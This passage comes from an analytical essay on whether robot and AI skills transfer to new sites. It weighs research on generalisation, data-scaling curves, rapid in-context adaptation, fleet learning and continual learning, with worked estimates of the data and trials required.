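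Changes in camera position are especially difficult. Yang, Finn and Sadigh (2025), in *Invariance Co-training for Robot Visual Generalization*, trained robots partly on still images of the same scene from several angles. With ten views of each scene, increasing the number of scenes from 100 to 10,000 raised the success rate at unfamiliar viewpoints from 27% to 43%. The researchers describe the gain as log-linear, with each tenfold increase in scenes adding about eight percentage points. Doubling the number of views from ten to twenty added another five points.

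Yang and colleagues got a much larger improvement by changing the method, also training networks to recognise when two pictures showed the same situation from different angles. On two tasks with a real robot, this raised success rates from new viewpoints by 40 percentage points over ordinary training on the same public data set, to 60% and 70%.

### Narrow data and a sharp fall

A company can also take a broadly trained model and train it further on a few recordings from the place where it will work. This worked well for π0.5 in Nguyen and colleagues' tests, but the success may last only while conditions stay the same. In *Grounded-Dreamer*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained π0.5 on 50 real demonstrations of each of seven tasks, including pressing a button and slicing a sausage. For comparison, they also trained it on the same number of synthetic demonstrations, made with a video-generating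 model and checked in a physics simulator. The table gives averages over the seven tasks, with 20 trials per task.

| Demonstrations used | Success in familiar conditions | Success in changed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 64% | 16% |
| Synthetic | 55% | 49% |

With real demonstrations, success on the individual tasks fell from 45–75% to 5–25%, even though π0.5 had earlier been trained in about a hundred homes. Success fell less with synthetic data because the researchers had deliberately varied the lighting and tablecloths in it. If the test changed some of the same things, this result may make synthetic data look better than it generally is. Real recordings with equally varied conditions would probably have helped too.

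A small experiment on predicting recorded robot movements showed a similar limit. Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robot Behavior Priors from Non-Robotic Synthetic Data*, compared a network trained on robot data with one trained only on abstract mathematical problems. The network trained on robot data predicted much better than the other on the data sets it had trained on, but slightly worse on the rest.

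### How new is a new place?

The results range from 13% to about 90% partly because "new" means something different in each test.

| Test | What was new | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lin, Hu and colleagues' towels and chargers | The building and the individual object | About 90% success |
| Black and colleagues' four chores | The room and the individual objects | About the same score as with local training |
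| Ai and colleagues' T-shirts | The pairing of a known robot with a known task | 80% success |
| Nguyen and colleagues' 124 sites, before local training | The site and often the task | At most 13% success in any category |

The four chores that Black and colleagues tested were all in π0.5's training data, and Physical Intelligence ran the tests on its own robots. Nguyen and colleagues' low scores came from tests in which the evaluators chose the tasks, so they don't refute the company's results. But they are probably a better guide to how a robot bought today would handle a task the company hadn't planned for.

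It is also getting harder to tell whether a task is new. Ai and colleagues collected no robot recordings of π0.7 loading an air fryer, but similar appliances appeared in videos of people and in data from other laboratories. They say there is so much training data that they can't be certain which tasks the model has seen. Whether the robot is improvising or remembering matters for predicting how it will do with the next appliance, because remembering won't help with one that nobody has filmed.

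The air fryer test also shows how much help a robot can get during a test. π0.7 would not have managed to cook a sweet potato if simply asked to, because the job takes several minutes and has many stages. It succeeded when a person talked it through each step, such as opening the air fryer and picking up the potato. The researchers then used those instructions to train a model to give the steps, and the robot did about as well with that model as it had with the person.

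A model trained in many places still lacks some facts about a new one. Physical Intelligence tested π0.5 on tidying a dresser where the jewellery belonged in one box and the hair ties in another. The robot data covered many bedrooms, but only video of a person tidying that dresser showed where things went. Adding such video roughly doubled performance across this and three other tasks.

### From 80% to leaving the robot alone

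Ai and colleagues report that π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time at tasks in its training data, and between 60% and 80% of the time at new tasks or new pairings of task and robot. These results are impressive for a research model, but a household robot with an 80% success rate would get four of the twenty shirts in a weekly wash wrong. By comparison, the robot that broke one dish a week handled more than 99.5% of its dishes safely.

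Long chores partly explain the gap. A robot that gets each step right 98% of the time completes a ten-step chore 82% of the time. To complete 99.5% of such chores, it would have to get each step right about 99.95% of the time, which means one-fortieth as many mistakes.

A robot that notices when it has failed could also try again. If each attempt has an independent 80% chance of success, at least one of three attempts will succeed 99.2% of the time. But failures in a new place may not be independent. An average of 80% could mean that the robot succeeds four times in five in every kitchen, or always in four kitchens and never in a fifth, where the drawers have unfamiliar handles. Trying again in the fifth kitchen won't help unless the robot can adapt as it works.

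Ten trials are too few to distinguish these cases, because eight successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%. The success count also doesn't measure how bad the failures are, and a broken glass on the floor matters much more than a badly folded shirt.

Companies can start using robots before they are fully reliable if people stand by to help. Physical Intelligence reports that a business using its models to fold laundry in laundromats and homes still relies on remote staff to step in, though less often as the models improve. For such a business, the number of interventions per hour is a more useful measure than success in a laboratory, because it determines how many robots one employee can look after.

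### If the curves continued

Lin, Hu and colleagues found that performance in new places followed a rough power law, which makes it possible to estimate how much more data a reliable robot would need. If E is the failure rate after training in N places and E₀ is the rate after N₀ places, then

E = E₀ (N/N₀)^(−β),

where β determines how quickly variety pays off. Their scores for objects give a rough idea of its size. The shortfall from a perfect score was just under 0.2 with eight objects and just under 0.1 with 32, so quadrupling the number of objects halved it, which makes β about 0.5.

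The table starts from their result, a failure rate of about 10% after training on data from 32 places, and shows how many places greater reliability would require. It includes two other values of β because so few points are not enough to measure β precisely.

| Failure rate wanted | Places if β = 0.4 | Places if β = 0.5 | Places if β = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 3,200 | 860 |
| 1 in 210 (a broken dish a week) | 65,000 | 14,000 | 2,500 |
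| 1 in 1,000 | 3.2 million | 320,000 | 23,000 |

A university laboratory can't practically visit 14,000 homes, but a company could record demonstrations in that many if it had enough customers. Sharing the data makes this practical, because each home has to supply only about 50 demonstrations and every robot can use the result. If the task needs a failure rate of one in a thousand, the number of homes required could be anywhere between that of a large town and that of a small country.

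These projections extend a curve measured in at most 32 places to thousands or millions, and it could bend in either direction. It would flatten if more varied training data couldn't fix the remaining failures, such as when the robot isn't strong enough to open a cabinet. Results from unfamiliar camera angles show how slow improvement can be. Yang and colleagues' method gains eight percentage points for every tenfold increase in scenes, so it would need about 7.5 billion scenes to reach 90% from those angles.

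However, it would make little sense to collect 7.5 billion scenes when a better way of training on existing data had already gained 40 points. A curve like this applies to one method and one type of data, and robotics methods have been changing every year. π0.7, released a year after π0.5, could follow instructions in unfamiliar kitchens far more reliably. A forecast based on π0.5's curve would have missed that improvement, and a forecast based on π0.7's curve may miss the next one.

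Even an accurate curve would describe only the average new place. With an overall failure rate of 1 in 210 across 14,000 homes, the robot could still fail every time in 60 of them.

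## Can an AI learn each new place quickly enough for the failures of copying not to matter?

A company can copy the ability to learn as well as the skill itself. This is the strongest reply to people who doubt the power of copying because some skills stopped working at a new site. Each copy would then adjust to its own site within minutes or days, and all the copies could do so at the same time. A robot that fails in 60 kitchens out of 14,000 is a much smaller problem if it can learn those kitchens in an afternoon. In the formula L + na, the extra work at each site (a) would be so small that the differences between sites would hardly matter.

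Yudkowsky's superintelligence, which needs only three frames of video, is the extreme version of this idea. Some robots and language models already adapt quickly, and experiments show roughly how long they take and which differences they cannot adapt to.

### Training a model to learn

In-context adaptation means adjusting to a new situation from recent observations, without changing the weights. A robot does this when one plate slips and it grips the next one harder. Meta-learning trains a model to do this well by having it practise in many different places, so that its weights hold a method for learning about a new place.

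The training program first creates a simulated place, choosing features such as the weight of the objects at random. It then lets the model make several attempts at a task there without revealing those features. The model remembers earlier attempts in the same place, but the program clears its memory before moving it to another. The program then adjusts the weights to increase the reward from all the attempts together, and repeats the process in new places. In simplified form, it looks for the weights θ that maximize

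E_M [ Σ_i Σ_t r(i, t) ],

where r(i, t) is the reward at moment t of attempt i, and E_M is the average over randomly chosen places M. Because later attempts count too, a model can gain by spending part of its first attempt finding out how the place works.

In the dishwasher example, a model that calculated w = a + bs could place plates correctly in both kitchens if its input included s, the number identifying the kitchen. A model trained by meta-learning can estimate s itself. If the first plate lands too far to one side, the model can infer the kind of rack and adjust where it places the second, without changing a or b.

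### Robots that adjust in seconds

*RMA* (Rapid Motor Adaptation) was an early success in getting a four-legged robot to walk on unfamiliar ground. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) trained the robot's controller in simulation, where it received eight numbers summarizing 17 facts about the robot and the ground, including friction, load and the strength of each motor. A real robot isn't given these numbers, so the researchers trained a second network to estimate them from the robot's last half second of movement. If the legs move less than the controller commanded, for example, the robot may be carrying something heavy.

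In simulated conditions slightly beyond those in its training, the robot succeeded 73.5% of the time with this second network and 52.1% without it. Giving the controller the true values raised success only to 76.2%. A rival method that collected 40,000 steps of local data, or nearly seven minutes of walking, succeeded 41.7% of the time because conditions kept changing before it could adapt. The real robot crossed oily plastic in 90% of trials and walked down a flight of outdoor steps in 70%, although its training had included no stairs.

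Half a second was enough because the robot had already practised for 1.2 billion simulated steps, or about 139 days of walking. The simulation took roughly a day on a desktop computer. These results favour copying the skill, since L is low and *a* is close to zero.

Later systems adapt to larger differences. In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) trained one network on randomly generated robots with legs or wheels, then tested it in simulation on ten commercial and research robots it had never controlled. On a scale where 1 means reaching the goal, it averaged 0.96 immediately and 0.98 after five seconds of practice, compared with 0.99 for networks trained separately for each robot. A real robot running the shared network kept walking when the researchers locked one of its knees, which they had not done in training. In harder cases, it fell at first and did better on later attempts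 because it still had the falls in memory. *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) describes a similar system that infers a robot's weight, joint limits and motor limits from its recent movements.

*RoboAda* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) addresses a problem much like the one that made Lee and colleagues' second arm fail. Its system corrects the commands that a trained network sends to a robot arm, without changing the network itself. After each short series of movements, it works out which commands would have produced the same motion on the original robot. If the arm moved only half as far as it should have, the system infers that the arm is weaker and sends larger commands.

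The system compares three explanations: that nothing has changed, that every command is being scaled or shifted by a fixed amount, or that the change depends on what the arm is doing, such as carrying a hidden load. It gives more weight to the explanations that better predict the next measurements. In simulation, the system raised the average success rate of five robot models from 27.8% to 62.9% across eleven physical changes that the cameras couldn't see. When commands had the wrong scale, it found the right one within four to six series of movements. It helped much less when the disturbances were random and averaged out to zero, because they left nothing stable to learn.

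Learning from recent history can also fail. *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) warns that a robot model given its own recent movements as input may just learn to repeat them. Repeating them works until the recent movements are unusual, which is likely when a robot is having trouble in a new place.

### Hours of practice for a new chore

Learning a new task takes longer than adjusting to a weak motor. Kowshik, Venkataraman and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt*, trained π0.5 on a single demonstration of each task. They then left π0.5 unchanged and trained a small extra network to correct its movements through practice, using only the success or failure of each attempt as feedback. On ten long tasks in simulation, the average success rate rose from 33.5% after the demonstration to 91.2% after practice. Without a demonstration, π0.5 never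 succeeded, so there were no successes to learn from and practice alone didn't help.

The researchers also had a real two-armed robot put a knife and a doughnut on a plate. Five to six hours of practice raised its success rate from 27% to 80%. They tested it only 15 times, so the true rate after practice could be from about 52% to 96%, but the improvement is probably real.

The robot learned a narrow skill. After practice, the model succeeded about 89% of the time on five of the simulated tasks, but it failed every time when the researchers swapped the starting positions of two objects. It coped better with moved objects after practising with a gradually wider range of positions, but objects that needed a new kind of grasp remained too difficult. People move things every day in a real kitchen, so a robot that learned this way might have to keep practising long after its first afternoon.

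### Working out the rules of a game

In some unfamiliar places, an AI must work out how things behave before it can do anything useful. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), by DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, tested this in a virtual world whose rules changed from task to task. Bringing a yellow ball near a black cube, for instance, might make both disappear and a new object appear. The team's agent, AdA, often had to discover such rules by trial and error, in attempts lasting 10 to 40 seconds each.

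On 30 tasks that AdA had not trained on, its scores improved over successive attempts about as quickly as human players' scores did, with no change to its weights. It tried different combinations of objects until one worked, then repeated the solution more efficiently. This ability came from training for 100 billion steps, or at least a century of play at normal speed, on tasks drawn from a pool of 25 billion. But AdA could not solve a task that people could, in which one object had to be used to move another. Its training had almost never included such a situation.

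Language models have recently made faster progress on a similar test. Chollet (2026) introduced ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small games without instructions, so players must discover both the rules and the goal. People could solve all of the games, but the best AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found that these two models, both from that spring, often identified what an action did without working out the general rule, or mistook the game for a familiar one. Sometimes they completed a level without learning what had made them succeed, which is another example of causal ambiguity.

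By September, *Schema* (2026) reported agents that played the 25 public games as efficiently as people playing for the first time. The agents wrote a program to predict what each action would do, corrected it when a prediction failed, and used it to plan. Agents that described the game in prose instead scored only 58.8% on a measure that combines levels completed with the number of actions taken. The same model could therefore learn a new environment much better when it had a good way to record and test its ideas.

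*How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, 2026) reported in October that models with well-designed supporting software had reached the top of the scale on the public games. Liu also recorded 64 people thinking aloud as they played. The people explored without a definite hypothesis more often than the models did, though both commonly tested hypotheses.

An inability that looked fundamental in March had largely disappeared seven months later, which is a reason to be cautious about calling any kind of adaptation impossible for AI. But only 25 of the 135 games are public, and developers can study those while designing their software. Games also suit fast learners, because the player sees the result of an action at once and a mistake sets the player back only a few moves.

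### How much can other sites teach?

A simple calculation shows what experience elsewhere can contribute. Suppose a robot's placements at a site are all off by the same distance, and the robot must find this offset to within 1 mm. Each trial measures the offset with a random error of 5 mm. Averaging n trials reduces the typical error to 5/√n mm, so a robot with no other information needs 25 trials.

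Now suppose pooled data give the average offset at other sites and show how much sites differ. The robot can use the average as its first guess. Precision is one divided by the square of the typical error, and the precision of the guess adds to that of the measurements:

1/ε² = n/σ² + 1/τ².

Here σ is the error of one measurement, τ is the standard deviation between sites, and ε is the error that remains. Rearranging gives the number of trials:

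n = σ²(1/ε² − 1/τ²).

| What pooled data show | Trials to reach 1 mm | Trials to reach 0.5 mm |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25 | 100 |
| Sites differ by 2 mm | 19 | 94 |
| Sites differ by 1.1 mm | 5 | 80 |

Knowledge of other sites is worth σ²/τ² measurements, however precise the answer must be. This is about 6 measurements if sites differ by 2 mm and about 21 if they differ by 1.1 mm. In the second case, it replaces most of the measurements needed for a rough answer but only a fifth of those needed for a precise one. More data from other sites can establish their average and spread, but not this site's own offset. The robot could skip measuring only if sites differed by no more than the acceptable error.

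The average of the other sites can also be a misleading first guess. When sites differ by 1.1 mm, a robot that has made five trials gives that average about 80% of the weight. If the new site is of a kind missing from the pooled data, and its offset is 5 mm from the average, the robot's estimate will typically be wrong by about 4 mm, while its calculated error will be about 1 mm. A robot that ignored the other sites and made 25 trials would do much better. Zhang and colleagues' method of comparing explanations offers some protection, because a bad first guess predicts the next measurements poorly.

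The formula gives the number of trials, and the time they take depends on the site. A walking robot gets information about the ground a hundred times a second, so even 25 measurements take only a quarter of a second, while a factory may wait weeks for a single measurement.

### A thousand sites at once

Suppose each of 1,000 sites needs ten days of adaptation. A single team visiting them one after another would take 27 years. If a copy of the AI works at each site at the same time, all the copies finish in ten days, although the total is still 10,000 days of work.

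A thousand human cooks can also get to know a thousand kitchens in the same ten days. The advantage of copying is that it can supply a thousand capable learners at short notice, and their findings can then be pooled.

Parallel learning requires enough of everything else. If robots, test equipment or supervisors are available for only k sites at a time, the work takes

10 × ⌈1,000/k⌉ days,

where the brackets mean rounding up. With enough supervisors for 50 sites, it takes 200 days.

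*Learning from Fleet Experience* shows how human supervision can become the limit on how fast robots learn. In a training run of less than eight hours, 96 robots made 9,834 attempts at packing a phone and its accessories into a box. Training with the full fleet raised the success rate from 79.2% to 98.3%. The robots learned from their own successful movements, so nobody had to demonstrate corrections. But people still had to reset the table, record whether each attempt succeeded and watch for danger, so all 96 robots stopped for an hour while the operators had lunch. Faults in the robots, computers and network occurred every 22 minutes on average but took up only 1.3% of the robots' time.

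An earlier stage of the same project relied more on people, who took control when a robot went wrong. On two of the five tasks, adding robots eventually stopped improving the results, and the researchers suggest that operators' limited attention may have been one reason. Training on a single robot sometimes made the model worse, perhaps because it learned the peculiarities of one robot and one operator. A thousand copies that each learned alone might have the same problem.

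It can therefore be better to start with only some of the sites. Suppose a company begins with 50 sites, at ten days each, and finds that sites differ as little as in the 1.1 mm case. The other 950 would need a fifth as many measurements, or about two days each. If the company could supervise 50 sites at a time, the whole job would take 48 days instead of 200. If supervision were unlimited, starting with 50 would take 12 days instead of 10 but would reduce the total work from 10,000 days to 2,400.

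### What a fast learner still has to wait for

Biological processes can make learning slow. If every measurement in the offset example were a two-week cell culture, five in a row would take ten weeks and 25 would take nearly a year. A plant with 25 suitable tanks could run them all in two weeks, but only if no run depended on the result of another. An AI might also save time by predicting a culture's result from its first few days, but it would have to wait for some cultures to finish to know whether its predictions were accurate.

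A copy also can't adapt to an event that hasn't happened yet, such as the first flood at an underpass that floods once in ten years. Fast adaptation can still make the first encounter less harmful, as when Kumar and colleagues' robot recovered after it began to slip, but it is much less useful when the first sign of trouble is the accident.

Some mistakes do too much damage for an AI to learn by making them. Kumar and colleagues used simulation to train their robot to adapt, because even three to five minutes of trial and error on rocky ground could have damaged it. Kowshik and colleagues' robot failed nearly three-quarters of the time before it practised, which is tolerable when handling a doughnut but not when handling wine glasses. A hospital can't tune a sepsis alarm by waiting to see which patients the alarm misses, though it can test the alarm on old records first. Nie and colleagues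 found that their AI agent could complete some robot tasks without any teaching. They still gave it demonstrations, partly because unguided exploration can lead a real robot into unsafe actions.

Adaptation makes copies harder to verify in one way: the robots no longer behave identically, so one robot's clean record is weaker evidence about the others. A company can respond by testing the method of adaptation. If robots adapt successfully at all 1,000 randomly chosen sites, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the method fails at fewer than about 0.3% of similar sites.

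That test gives little evidence about mistakes an adapted robot might make only once a year. Checking for such rare faults may be part of why Waymo still spends months on each new city. Nie and colleagues suggest that robots in a fleet could share strategies while "each receiver re-grounds and verifies them locally," so even advocates of fast learning may accept that some checking has to be done locally.

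### Do the weights have to keep changing?

Continual learning is the ability to keep improving during use without losing earlier skills. AI researchers disagree about whether a system can do this with its context and notes alone or must also change its weights.

Dwarkesh Patel argued in 2025 that the lack of continual learning was a major obstacle to AI doing most people's jobs. Human employees become useful over months, as they pick up context and make many small corrections, while a language model loses most of what it learned when a session ends. Patel compared relying on written notes to teaching the saxophone by having each new student read about the last one's mistakes. His argument is about tacit knowledge, and it applies most strongly to physical skills.

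Nie and colleagues defend keeping weights fixed. Their robot system stores what it learns in written blocks. In a very small experiment, a robot with six blocks failed all six trials, but with two more blocks and the same weights, it succeeded in four. The standard test setup in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* similarly lets a model select which notes to carry forward.

The experiments on robots suggest both sides are partly right. Notes were enough to teach the rules of a game. Kowshik and colleagues had to train new weights for the finer control needed to pick up a knife, but only in the small extra network. A company could keep one such network for each kitchen, much as Ge and colleagues' agents kept a module for each task.

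In *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026) think the variety of training matters more than the amount. They argue that agents trained in a few fixed environments often fail when the rules change, and that more practice under the old rules won't fix this. They want developers to generate many environments with different rules, so that agents have to learn how to adapt. This is a position paper, not an experiment, but AdA's results support it. Agents trained on the pool of 25 billion tasks adapted better than agents of the same size trained on 200 million, and the larger model gained more from the extra variety.

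The best evidence for fast adaptation would come from sites that the developer didn't choose. Researchers could send robots to a hundred ordinary kitchens and record how many hours each took to become reliable, how much it broke while learning and how often a person had to help. The optimists' case would be much stronger if most robots needed only a day or two and a second hundred kitchens took less time than the first. Sceptics would have a stronger case if robots kept failing when a kitchen differed in a way their training hadn't covered, or if learning became almost instant but opening a new site still took months.

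A longer experiment could test the two views of continual learning. Two copies of the same model could work in similar offices or factories for six months, one keeping only notes and the other also updating its weights. If the first copy stopped improving after a few weeks while the second kept improving, Patel's objection would still stand. If they did equally well, developers could leave the shared weights unchanged between major updates and keep each site's lessons in files that people could read.
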